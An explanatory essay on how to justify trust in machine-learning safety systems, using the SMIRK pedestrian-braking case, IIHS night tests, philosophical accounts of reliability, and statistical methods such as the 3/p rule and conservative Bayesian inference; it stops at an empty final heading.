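# Trust in AI systems and how to judge the case for it

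## Trust, trustworthiness and safety cases

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking is a driver-assistance system that monitors the road ahead and brakes when the car is about to hit someone. Many such systems use machine learning to recognise people. A training procedure adjusts a program over many labelled images until its outputs match the labels, so nobody specifies what a person looks like. Similar methods now help to fly aircraft, read medical scans and run industrial plant. In each case, somebody has to decide whether the system deserves the trust that passengers, patients or passers-by place in it, and machine learning makes that decision unusually hard to justify.

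SMIRK is a pedestrian braking system that a group of Swedish companies and researchers built to run in a driving simulator. It is a convenient example because its makers published all of it, including the safety documents. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. A radar tracks objects in front of the car. When the estimated time to collision drops below four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters (numbers set by training). If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network compares the image with the training images and rejects it if it is too unfamiliar. A few hand-written rules also check that the detection is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power. The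 detector is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from code a programmer wrote.

Even if such a detector were 99% accurate on its developers' test set, a collection of labelled images they kept out of training, that would not yet justify trusting the car. This accuracy would exceed SMIRK's own target, which is 93% for pedestrians within 80 metres.

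First, the figure measures accuracy per image, but safety depends on whether the detector spots each pedestrian in time. A camera that takes ten images a second gives the detector about forty chances to spot a pedestrian in the last four seconds before impact. If errors fell at random, one miss in a hundred images would hardly matter, because the detector would spot the pedestrian in neighbouring images. But a coat that confuses the detector in one image will probably confuse it in the next. At the extreme, the detector could spot ninety-nine pedestrians in every image, miss the hundredth in all forty, and still be 99% accurate. SMIRK has a separate requirement that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector may miss the pedestrian in no more than one.

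An average can also hide poor performance in the conditions that matter most. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American motor insurers, has found that automatic pedestrian braking cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads, although most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports tests in which researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards a dummy in various clothes and under various levels of street lighting. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 hit it in 84% and 88% of runs, and neither slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips arranged like those on road workers' clothing. The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in an earlier IIHS night test.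 That test could not have revealed the effect of the strips, however many times it was repeated, because its dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers.

### Trust and trustworthiness

People trust a system, in the sense that matters for safety, when they rely on it and could be harmed if it fails. Trustworthiness is the system's actual ability to do what people rely on it to do, whether or not anyone trusts it. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) add that both are always relative to a "contract", meaning a stated or implied expectation about behaviour in some context. A driver may trust a car to brake for someone crossing in daylight but not at night. The claim that a car is trustworthy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task and the conditions.

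Reliance is a behaviour, either leaving a task to the system or acting on its output. Researchers who study people working with AI often reserve the word "trust" for an attitude, and people can have one without the other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. In the interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students called AI terrible at maths but relied on it anyway because no other help was available at two in the morning. Heavy use of a system is therefore weak evidence of what its users believe about it, and no evidence that it works. Pedestrians have no say in which braking system an approaching car uses, yet they bear much of the harm if it fails.

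People can trust a system more or less than its trustworthiness warrants. A driver who stops looking out for people on an unlit road because the car has emergency braking trusts the system beyond its ability. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) calls this overtrust. It calls the opposite mistake undertrust, as when a driver switches off a good system after a single false alarm and loses its protection against crashes. The paper takes the term calibrated trust from earlier work on automation and uses it for confidence that matches what the system can and cannot do.

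People can trust a system the right amount for the wrong reasons. Jacovi and colleagues count trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and they propose testing this by asking whether trust would fall if someone secretly made the system worse. In their example, a user trusts a model because it has a polished interface. The user may often be right, since well-funded teams tend to produce both good interfaces and good models. But the trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model got worse and the interface didn't change. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the usual laboratory version of the test, in which experimenters vary how trustworthy a tool is and measure whether people's reliance changes accordingly.

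Emergency braking might not do well on this test. In IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls it a feature "that we now tend to take for granted". Harkey was talking about whether a new car has the feature, but if drivers also take its performance for granted, they are trusting it because it is listed on the specification sheet. They would trust it equally in the Honda and the Subaru, so their trust would be unwarranted in both cars, although the Subaru's owner may never have reason to regret it.

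### Hazards, assurance and the safety case

Drivers cannot examine a braking system themselves. For their trust to depend on whether the system is trustworthy, someone else has to examine it and write down the reasons for their conclusion in a form that others can check.

This work begins with hazards, which *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines as circumstances with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. Borg and colleagues identified two for SMIRK. The car may miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, though an attentive driver can still brake. It may also brake for a "ghost" (an animal or traffic cone that the detector mistakes for a person), and the driver has no chance to counteract this. A single accuracy figure combines these two errors, so SMIRK's requirements limit them separately. The detector's miss rate for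 pedestrians within 50 metres must not exceed 7%, and it may produce no more than one false detection per thousand images.

Whether the detector meets such targets depends on where it has to work. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to function, and SMIRK's is deliberately tiny:

- a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, with clear lane markings
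- clear weather and overhead sun
- a speed of at most 70 km/h, with no other traffic
- at most one pedestrian, upright, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed

A person sitting in the road falls outside the domain, as does a second pedestrian. Narrowing the domain makes claims easier to support but useful to fewer people.

Assurance is the work of justifying a claim that a system will fail no more often than a stated bound, for instance once in a million demands. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish this from making the system more reliable. They welcome the large body of recent research that has made AI more reliable, but a more reliable system is still unassured if it has no justified bound. Confidence is the degree of belief that the claim is true, which is separate from the failure rate in the claim. For example, an engineer can be 95% confident that a system fails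 at most once in a million demands. In *Building Confidence*, Haugen (2025), who works at the Norwegian assurance company DNV, would drop the word "trust" for equipment altogether. Haugen ties trust to an agent's intentions and holds that a technical system can merit only confidence, by demonstrated capability. This view has some merit, since a brake has no intentions, but people do speak of trusting their brakes, and they need the same evidence whichever word they use.

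A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. (An assurance case is the same thing for any property, such as security.) The practice took hold in the British nuclear industry and spread to offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform fire of 1988. Every safety case has three kinds of part. Claims are statements that can be true or false and need support, evidence consists of observations and measurements, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claims. Reduced to four lines, a case for a detector like SMIRK's might read:

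- Claim: in daylight on clear rural roads, the detector misses pedestrians within 50 metres in no more than 7% of images.
- Argument: the test images cover the people, distances and angles that occur on those roads, so the miss rate in the test will carry over to the road.
- Evidence: the detector's results on images of people who appear nowhere in the training data.
- Evidence: a log of how engineers produced the test images and checked them against the list of road conditions.

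An announcement that a detector is 99% accurate on a test set gives the third line without the second. A sceptic should examine the second line first, because a detector can fail on the road even when every figure in the evidence is correct. In SMIRK's simulator, that line is fairly easy to defend because scripts control what can appear. It would need a new defence for a real road, and Borg and colleagues stress that SMIRK should never be put in a real vehicle.

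The top claim here covers only one component and one type of error, and doesn't establish whether the car stops in time. Correct detection doesn't guarantee correct braking, and the car can also brake correctly after a detection error. Borg and colleagues show an image in which the detector drew a box far larger than the pedestrian. Their scoring counts this as a false detection, although braking for that person would have been correct. A full case therefore arranges claims in a hierarchy, where claims about components support claims about the vehicle. For SMIRK's recognition component alone, in its very narrow operating domain, the case draws on 34 documents, data sets and test records.

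### What machine learning takes away

Assurance of conventional software relied on steps that people could trace from hazards to code. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, engineers list the hazards and write requirements, which state what the system must bring about in the world. They derive specifications of what each part does from the requirements, then write the code from the specifications. Reviewers check that the requirements would control the hazards, that the specifications satisfy the requirements, and that the code satisfies the specifications. They also check that any other code, such as unused parts of a software library, can do no harm. Testing supplements these checks but cannot replace them, because nobody could run enough tests to account for very rare failures.

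SMIRK's radar logic fits the pattern well. The requirement to act when a collision is less than four seconds away becomes a short calculation from distance and relative speed. A reviewer can read the calculation, work an example by hand and trace each line back to the sentence that required it. A reviewer can't do any of this for the next step, the pedestrian detector.

SMIRK's requirements state that the detector shall identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance". That is a reasonable goal, but no programmer could turn it into rules about pixels, and no reviewer could tell whether a given set of rules was complete. Borg and colleagues instead trace their requirements to data, so the examples in effect serve as the specification. The images must show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, from every angle at which the camera can catch an upright person, and at paces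 from standing still to running.

Reading the finished component does not help much either. It has 7.5 million parameters, which is few by current standards, yet no reviewer can point to the ones that implement a given requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby note that researchers have linked some clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but they judge this to be some way short of the understanding that assurance needs. The opacity perhaps does most harm to the reviewers' last check, the search for unwanted extras. Reviewers inspecting a conventional program might find a stray rule that ignores anything with reflective strips on its limbs, but a neural network could behave the same way without any separate line of code for them to find.

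A gap in the training data can cause a fault in the product even when the code has no mistakes. The simulator that supplied SMIRK's images has no girls or female road workers, so the data cannot show how the detector handles them. Test data have the same weakness. Jacovi and colleagues say a test result can justify trust only if the labels are right, the examples are representative, the world has not changed much since the data were collected, and the score measures what people actually rely on. Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Changed conditions can also affect a conventional program, but a reviewer can check its written assumptions.

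All of this comes up again whenever a model is retrained. Most sector standards already require manufacturers to re-test and re-certify a safety system when they change it, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies. When a conventional program changes, reviewers can often focus on the changed lines and the code that depends on them. But retraining can alter every parameter at once, so it is unclear how much of the old evidence still applies to the new version. Developers who keep collecting data will also want new versions often.

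None of this makes a learned component unsafe. The Subaru stopped for the dummy in nearly every run, whatever the dummy wore. But we can no longer tell in advance, from a system's design, that it will behave like the Subaru and not like the Honda. Anyone who has to rely on such systems or approve them therefore faces three questions. What could justify trust in a component that nobody can fully specify or read? How can an outsider test whether an argument for trusting it is sound? Why do different domains accept such different answers?

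The way regulators work already contributes to the last of these. The National Academies committee says the US Federal Aviation Administration generally gets involved early in the development of an aircraft safety system, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), its counterpart for cars, more often gets involved near the end. The committee also warns that quick deployment can leave trust "presumed until there are demonstrated failures", and would rather have manufacturers show that a system is safe enough before it is broadly used.

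Emergency braking spread through American cars in roughly the way that worries the committee. In 2016, twenty carmakers promised to fit it. To meet the promise, a system only had to slow the car by 10 mph in one of two low-speed tests, or by 5 mph in both. IIHS notes that many current systems do far better. A binding federal standard, which covers pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight, was due to apply from September 2029, but in November 2026 the regulator proposed waiting until 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the delay to preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which the systems still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

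## Theories of what justifies trust in an opaque system

Anyone deciding whether to trust a pedestrian detector like SMIRK's can judge it by what they can find out about how it reaches its answers and by its record of getting them right. Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough without understanding how the system works. Engineers have a similar dispute, but they can also design the rest of the car to depend less on the detector.

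### Contracts, reasoning and behaviour

Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust is warranted only if it depends on the system's ability to keep a contract, and they insist on making explicit what the system is being trusted to do. A hospital could trust a model to be accurate on average, or to work equally well for patients of different races, and evidence of average accuracy is not evidence that the model works equally well across races.

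Even a contract to be "correct" must specify what that means. A credit-scoring model might be right only half the time, no better than a coin toss, but usually right about one group of applicants and usually wrong about another. A loan officer who learns this pattern can trust the model on the first group, although its overall accuracy hasn't changed. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell which cases it gets right, and a single accuracy figure isn't enough for that.

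They then identify two sources of warranted trust. The first, intrinsic trust, comes from the system's reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. It requires users to understand how the model really reaches its answers and to already have some idea of what good reasoning for the task looks like. A small decision tree, which is a chain of simple questions, is easy to follow, but a layperson reading one for diagnosing a rare disease still can't tell whether it asks the right questions.

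Extrinsic trust comes from observed behaviour, as when the doctor has a long history of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues describe it as trust in the evaluation, which may be an expert's opinion, records from actual use or a test set. Records from use are the most realistic, but nobody chooses which cases they include. A test set is more artificial, but testers can design it to check one contract, for example by filling it with pedestrians at night. Any driver who relied on the Honda's "advanced" rating had extrinsic trust in the car, and the weak point of that trust was that the evaluation didn't include reflective clothing.

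### Justification without seeing inside

Intrinsic trust in a large neural network is mostly unattainable, so the case for trusting one depends largely on whether outside evidence is enough by itself. Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that it is.

The opposing view is that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output only if someone can show how the algorithm produced it. In 2020, for example, researchers used a drug-search system from the company BenevolentAI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. An advocate of transparency would justify this result by tracing it through the system's graph of diseases, genes and drugs, which links baricitinib to a protein involved in the virus's entry into cells.

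Durán's alternative, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs. People can be justified in believing what they see without knowing how the eye works. Similarly, Durán holds that an output is justified if and only if it comes from a reliable algorithm, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. This is a claim about the algorithm's tendency over an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not come up yet, so a track record alone can't establish it. Durán infers it from three types of "reliability indicator":

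- technical performance, such as low error rates, validation against independent data and design methods with a history of success
- scientific practice, such as the involvement of experts and a basis in established theory
- social scrutiny, such as replication and debate among the scientists who would use the results

Scrutiny changed how far researchers accepted the baricitinib result. Other scientists warned that the drug could weaken antiviral defences, especially in people with poor immunity, and the original team largely agreed.

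Durán's main example of accuracy without justification is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. On about 1,850 identity photos it scored 0.954. Durán reads this as 95% accuracy, but the score is the chance that the network ranks a random criminal's photo above a random non-criminal's. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original had probably detected a real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán argues that its output still could not justify believing that someone is a criminal, because the network has no connection to what is known about crime from law, psychology or social science.

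Durán also thinks transparency would have helped little, since it would only have revealed which features produced the score. This seems to dismiss transparency too quickly, because learning that a criminal detector uses only facial features is a good reason to distrust it. Durán concedes in a footnote that an advocate of explanations could argue this way. Knowing how a system works may be enough to justify distrusting it, even if it isn't needed to trust it.

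For safety, a bigger problem is that computational reliabilism sets no bound on failures. Its standard, that a system be reliable "most of the time", is far too weak for a brake. Durán also leaves open how to weigh the indicators and what to do when they conflict, so two careful assessors could draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, objects that even a reliable algorithm may not deserve trust. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays, taking the negative examples from one public collection and the positive ones from another. The model does very well in tests, but it has learned to use irrelevant differences between the collections, such as how much space the images leave above the patient's shoulders.

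Vandenburgh compares this to reading the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. The person had good reason to hold the belief, but it is true by luck. High accuracy can also mean very little when a condition is rare. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that labels every patient healthy is right 98% of the time.

Vandenburgh requires users to be in a position to *know* that an output is correct, meaning their belief could not easily have been false. Testers can look for violations of this condition by changing a part of the input that shouldn't affect the output. For example, researchers working on real Covid detectors combined healthy lungs with background features from infected patients' images, and the model did worse.

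A model can meet this requirement even if it takes account of something irrelevant, provided that this never changes its answer. It also doesn't have to withstand every conceivable attack. A mule disguised as a zebra could fool most of us, but we can still recognise zebras where nobody is playing that trick. The objection doesn't bring back the demand for full transparency, because testers can check for robustness without reading the network. Tools that highlight influential parts of an image do help them decide what to change.

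A reliabilist could reply that a model that depends on shoulder room will make mistakes when the images change, so the tests overestimated its reliability. Durán's indicators do include tolerance of changed conditions. The two views differ only when a model's reliance on an irrelevant feature never causes errors in use. Safety depends on the rate of harmful failures in use, so the reliabilist seems right about the goal. But Vandenburgh is right about the evidence, because nobody can promise that every hospital will position its patients in the same way.

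### Reliable in which cases?

Another of Vandenburgh's examples is a detector that distinguishes Covid patients from healthy people but mistakes SARS for Covid. The same detector is reliable where SARS is rare and unreliable in a hospital with many SARS patients. A reliability figure therefore needs a reference class, the set of cases over which successes and failures are counted.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out in 1949 that any single event belongs to many reference classes, which give different probabilities. Reliabilists have a related difficulty in deciding which process produced a belief. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of my belief that I am looking at a computer. The process that produced it can be described as vision, as vision under favourable conditions, or as vision under favourable conditions at this place and time. Each description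 could have a different success rate.

The choice of class matters for a road worker crossing an unlit street, who can be counted as a pedestrian, a pedestrian in the dark, or a pedestrian in the dark wearing reflective strips. Based on the IIHS findings, automatic braking would look worse in each narrower class. The narrowest class is the most relevant, but narrower classes contain less data, and in a class with one event the failure rate can only be 0% or 100%.

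*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because people construct probabilities and so there is no uniquely true one that a choice of class could get wrong. That may remove the metaphysical puzzle, but a regulator still has to decide which probability to use.

Engineers usually deal with this by fixing the class of cases in advance. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the classical definition of reliability requires a clear definition of failure, bounded operating conditions and an operational profile, which is the mix of demands the system will face. The paper expresses doubt that this definition transfers directly to AI agents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends tying each reported incident rate to a specific version of the measurement procedure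 rather than treating it as a property of the model alone.

### Assuring the component or what surrounds it

Traditional assurance requires insight into a system, because reviewers have to understand why it is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two responses when a learned component makes this impossible. Under what they call the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to assure the component itself through careful training, internal safeguards and automated examination. Under the dependability perspective, engineers also aim for a system that is trustworthy in the ordinary sense, but they place little or no trust in the component and rely on what surrounds it, such as a simpler monitor that can override it. Engineers developed similar methods years ago for putting off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin into critical systems.

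The dependability perspective still requires insight, but into a different part of the system. It works well for an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the drone strays, and a conventional guidance system can take over. Reviewers need to understand those two systems but not the AI.

The same approach is harder to apply to a car on a public road. A monitor must detect pedestrians to check the car's actions, and conventional software can build only a crude picture of a street. A monitor that uses the learned component's picture will miss every pedestrian that the component misses, while one that builds its own may intervene too often. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car whose main system correctly identifies a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, while the backup detects an unknown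 obstruction and brakes hard. Emergency braking also does not prevent many other kinds of accident.

The trustworthiness perspective avoids these crude interventions, but it can't yet support strong claims. Developers don't understand large networks well enough to show from a network's design that its failure rate is very low. By 2025, methods that guarantee stable outputs under small changes to the input had scaled only to relatively simple systems. Such a guarantee would not be enough, because a detector's output can be stable and still wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby add that work in this tradition often fails to assess potential harms realistically.

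They see a spectrum because designers can give a learned component partial credit. In the cardboard box example, a second learned system focused on safety could change lanes early, so that the crude backup rarely has to act. The safety case would then need to claim only that the learned parts keep emergency stops tolerably rare, and could make its strongest claim about the backup. This is a sensible way to use weak evidence, and I expect most workable designs to lie in between. It still requires a backup that can handle every serious hazard, which is much easier to arrange for the drone than for the car.

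### Trust or mere reliance

Some philosophers would object that all of this concerns reliance and that machines are not the kind of thing anyone can trust. The distinction between reliance and trust goes back to Annette Baier (1986). We rely on a stool to hold our weight, but if it collapses we have no reason to feel betrayed, because it had no intentions towards us.

Jacovi and colleagues reply that people do attribute intentions to AI, so their attitude towards it is trust. This may describe people accurately, but it doesn't show that the attitude is appropriate. Bloomfield and Rushby think the attitude exposes users to risk. Following the security expert Bruce Schneier, they contrast trusting a friend to post a letter with trusting the postal service to deliver it. We trust the friend because we know their character, and the postal service because rules, management and laws constrain it.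 They consider only the second kind of trust suitable for AI. They also translate Jacovi's contract into engineering terms, treating the contract as the system's requirements and a breach as a hazard.

The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp reply to Baier more directly. They argue that an AI system is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to meet the obligations that come from its function. A brake, for example, has a function and can fail at it without having any intentions.

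The objection is right that intentions matter, but the relevant intentions are those of people. Vandenburgh mentions a diagnostic algorithm that happens to give trustworthy diagnoses, though its designers wanted to maximise hospital profit. Its record is a good reason to believe today's diagnosis. But a patient who knew the designers' aim would have reason to worry that the next version might be less accurate if accuracy stopped being profitable.

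### Relying on this output, now

A reliable system can still leave its user unsure about a particular answer. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) propose that a professional is justified in relying on a particular output only if, in addition to accuracy, three conditions hold. The system must make the limits of its competence clear in a way that users can act on. Users must be able to inspect and contest the basis of the output, so a citation is not enough unless they can check that it supports the claim. The system must also treat users and affected communities as legitimate sources of knowledge.

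The requirement to signal limits helps with the reference class problem, because users can learn from a good warning when an average no longer applies to their case. The requirement to respect users' knowledge is harder to defend as a condition of justification, since a system could give the right answer without taking a patient's experience into account. This requirement matters most when the patient knows something that would have corrected the answer. Karnatak and colleagues offer principles but no way to measure them. They intend the principles for advice that people reason with, unlike an automated braking decision, which a pedestrian can't inspect or contest.

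Evidence can also become stale. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that helps Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The record is still true of the old draft, but it no longer justifies submitting the application. In the paper's formal account, a system must therefore check that a claim is reliable, that the evidence for it is current, that the system has the authority to act, and that the rules permit the proposed action.

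An agent that went ahead based on the old record would fail Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust, because it would go ahead whether or not the new draft was ready. Engineers would make the same mistake if they approved a retrained pedestrian detector based on its predecessor's test report.

The system can check for staleness only if it can observe the relevant changes. Alglave and Cousot show that a sound safeguard may approve an action only if that action would be acceptable in every situation that fits the available observations. If the agent can't tell whether Oma has replaced her photograph with an unsuitable one, it has to look again or refuse to submit, even when the photograph is fine.

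## Statistical evidence from tests and operation

A long run without failures is the most obvious reason to trust a system whose internal workings nobody can interpret. The strength of this evidence depends on how long the run is and how rare the failures are supposed to be. The most dangerous failures must be very rare, and showing that they are takes a discouragingly long run.

### The 3/p rule

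Suppose a system fails on each trial with the same unknown probability p, and that one trial has no effect on the next. A trial could be one demand on an emergency brake or one mile of driving. The system then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. If some value of p makes a clean run very unlikely, and the system has a clean run anyway, testers can reject that value. By convention they reject it "at 95% confidence" once

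(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives n ≈ 3/p.

To show that a brake fails less than once in 1,000 demands, testers need 2,995 demands without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 4,700 demands, which is a lot of work but quite feasible. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion hours. By the same rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still need 340 years. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* it also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

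The 95% means that if the system's failure rate were as high as p, a run with this few failures would happen at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the claim is true. To judge that probability, an assessor also has to consider how plausible such a high failure rate was before the run.

The best-known application of the rule is a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show that they are at least as safe as the average driver. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are 20% safer would take almost 5 billion miles, allowing for the deaths that would still occur. Waymo had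 driven just over 20 million autonomous miles when *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) revisited these figures. Its fleet has since driven far enough for researchers to compare its crash record with that of human drivers, at least for crashes that are much more common than fatal ones.

Counting events more common than deaths gives results sooner, but those results may measure something other than the risk of death. One such event is a disengagement, when control passes from the software to a human test driver. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted forecasting models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. They found the forecasts useful for planning tests but warned against treating a falling rate as a sign of safety. The rate may fall because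 test drivers come to trust the software too much as it improves and fail to step in when they should. A company also has less reason to improve safety if it can improve its disengagement figures instead.

### An even chance of as much again

A clean record can also serve as a forecast. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that fails at random at an unknown rate of λ failures per hour. It survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). An observer who knows nothing about the program might start by treating every value of λ as equally likely. This starting belief is the prior. After t hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem tells the observer to weight each value of λ by how probable it made that outcome. Averaging the chance of surviving another s hours over these weights gives

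t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, and a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. An observer needs to have seen 19 hours without failure to be 95% sure of the next hour. A program must already have run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of running for a billion more.

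Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic. It assumes that a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour is as likely as a rate between zero and one, though no serious developer would test a program that failed 1,000 times an hour. They therefore also asked what an observer would need to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a program has an even chance of running a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the observer must already have put that chance at 45.8%, so the test adds only about four percentage points.

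### Conservative Bayesian inference

Strong conclusions therefore have to come mostly from what people knew before the test, and this knowledge is hard to express. Standard Bayesian methods need a complete prior, with a probability for every range of failure rates, but engineers rarely have grounds for one. They tend to pick a mathematically convenient curve, and when the test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on that choice.

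Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In its simplest form, an assessor states only a probability c that the system has no faults relevant to safety, based on design reviews and similar evidence. The method then assumes the worst about everything else:

1. With probability c the system has no faults, so it passes every trial.
2. With probability 1 − c it has faults and fails on each trial with some unknown probability p. It then passes n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. Call this number x.
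3. Overall, the chance of passing n trials is c + (1 − c)x.
4. The chance of passing those n trials and then m more is c + (1 − c)x^(1 + m/n), because a faulty system passes n + m trials with probability (1 − p)^(n + m), which equals x^(1 + m/n).
5. Dividing the fourth result by the third gives the chance of passing m more trials after passing n. The assessor doesn't know x, so they use whichever value between 0 and 1 makes this chance smallest.

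The guaranteed chance of surviving m more trials is therefore the minimum over x of

(c + (1 − c)x^(1 + m/n)) / (c + (1 − c)x)

It is enough to consider the single worst value of x, because spreading the doubt over several values can only raise the result. This value describes a system of middling quality, since a terrible system would probably have failed the test already and an excellent one would probably survive the next period too. With c = 0.95 and m = n, the minimum is at x ≈ 0.49, meaning that a faulty system had about an even chance of passing the test.

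| Prior probability of no faults | Guaranteed survival with no test | After n clean trials, for n more | After n clean trials, for 10n more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 95% | 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

The result differs greatly from the even chance given by a uniform prior, mostly because of the choice of prior. An assessor who starts at 95% can claim a 95% chance of survival without running a test, and the test raises this to only 96.4% for the next 10n trials. The test helps more in the near future, where it cuts the risk of failure from 5% to 1.3%. If c is zero, the formula gives zero however long the test was.

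So it matters where c comes from. One source is the developers' track record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded on all of n similar projects, and nothing else is known about the method, the expected chance of success on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, and it takes eighteen out of eighteen to reach 95%. Few developers have that many comparable projects, or know which of their products were free of faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that nobody collects statistics on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

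High confidence in a system has been wrong before. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives two examples, both involving systems that were expensively developed and verified. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

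### Priors for systems that make mistakes

A perception model almost certainly has faults, though a simple shutdown program may well have none. Even SMIRK's requirements allow for some missed pedestrians. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites an evaluation of sixteen pedestrian detectors, all state of the art at the time, which found persistent errors across six data sets. For a perception model, then, c is practically zero, and the simplest version of the method can't be used.

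Studies of vehicles use a weaker belief, that the failure rate is probably below some small number. Zhao and colleagues imagine a company that aims to make its cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. Before road testing, an assessor is 90% confident that the company has succeeded. The assessor also accepts that no car can have fewer than one fatality per 10^15 miles, since a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect. To become 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, the assessor needs 69 million miles without a fatality, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who was 10% confident at the start needs 476 million.

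These figures are so far apart because the two assessors start from very different odds. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1, so road testing has to improve the first assessor's odds by a factor of only about two. The second assessor starts at odds of 1 to 9, which testing has to improve by a factor of 171.

The saving of 200 million miles therefore depends on justifying 90% confidence, before any testing, that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple conventional backup could justify it. That would be reasonable for a vehicle in a fenced-off mine, but such backups are much less effective on city streets, where starting with that much confidence would be extraordinary.

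The method also requires far more driving once there have been fatalities. Zhao and colleagues consider a fleet that has had 43, about what RAND's 5 billion miles would produce if the cars were 20% safer than human drivers. Even with the 90% prior, conservative Bayesian inference requires 79 billion miles to support the claim that the cars are 20% safer. No amount of driving without fatalities can justify claiming a rate below the company's original target, because the assessor never stated any belief about rates below it.

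*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists prior confidence that a system will pass a given number of tests as another belief the method can start from. It also suggests that theoretical bounds on how well a network generalises from its training data could be a source of evidence. Such bounds would help only if the training data resembled the inputs the network receives in use.

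### What the calculations take for granted

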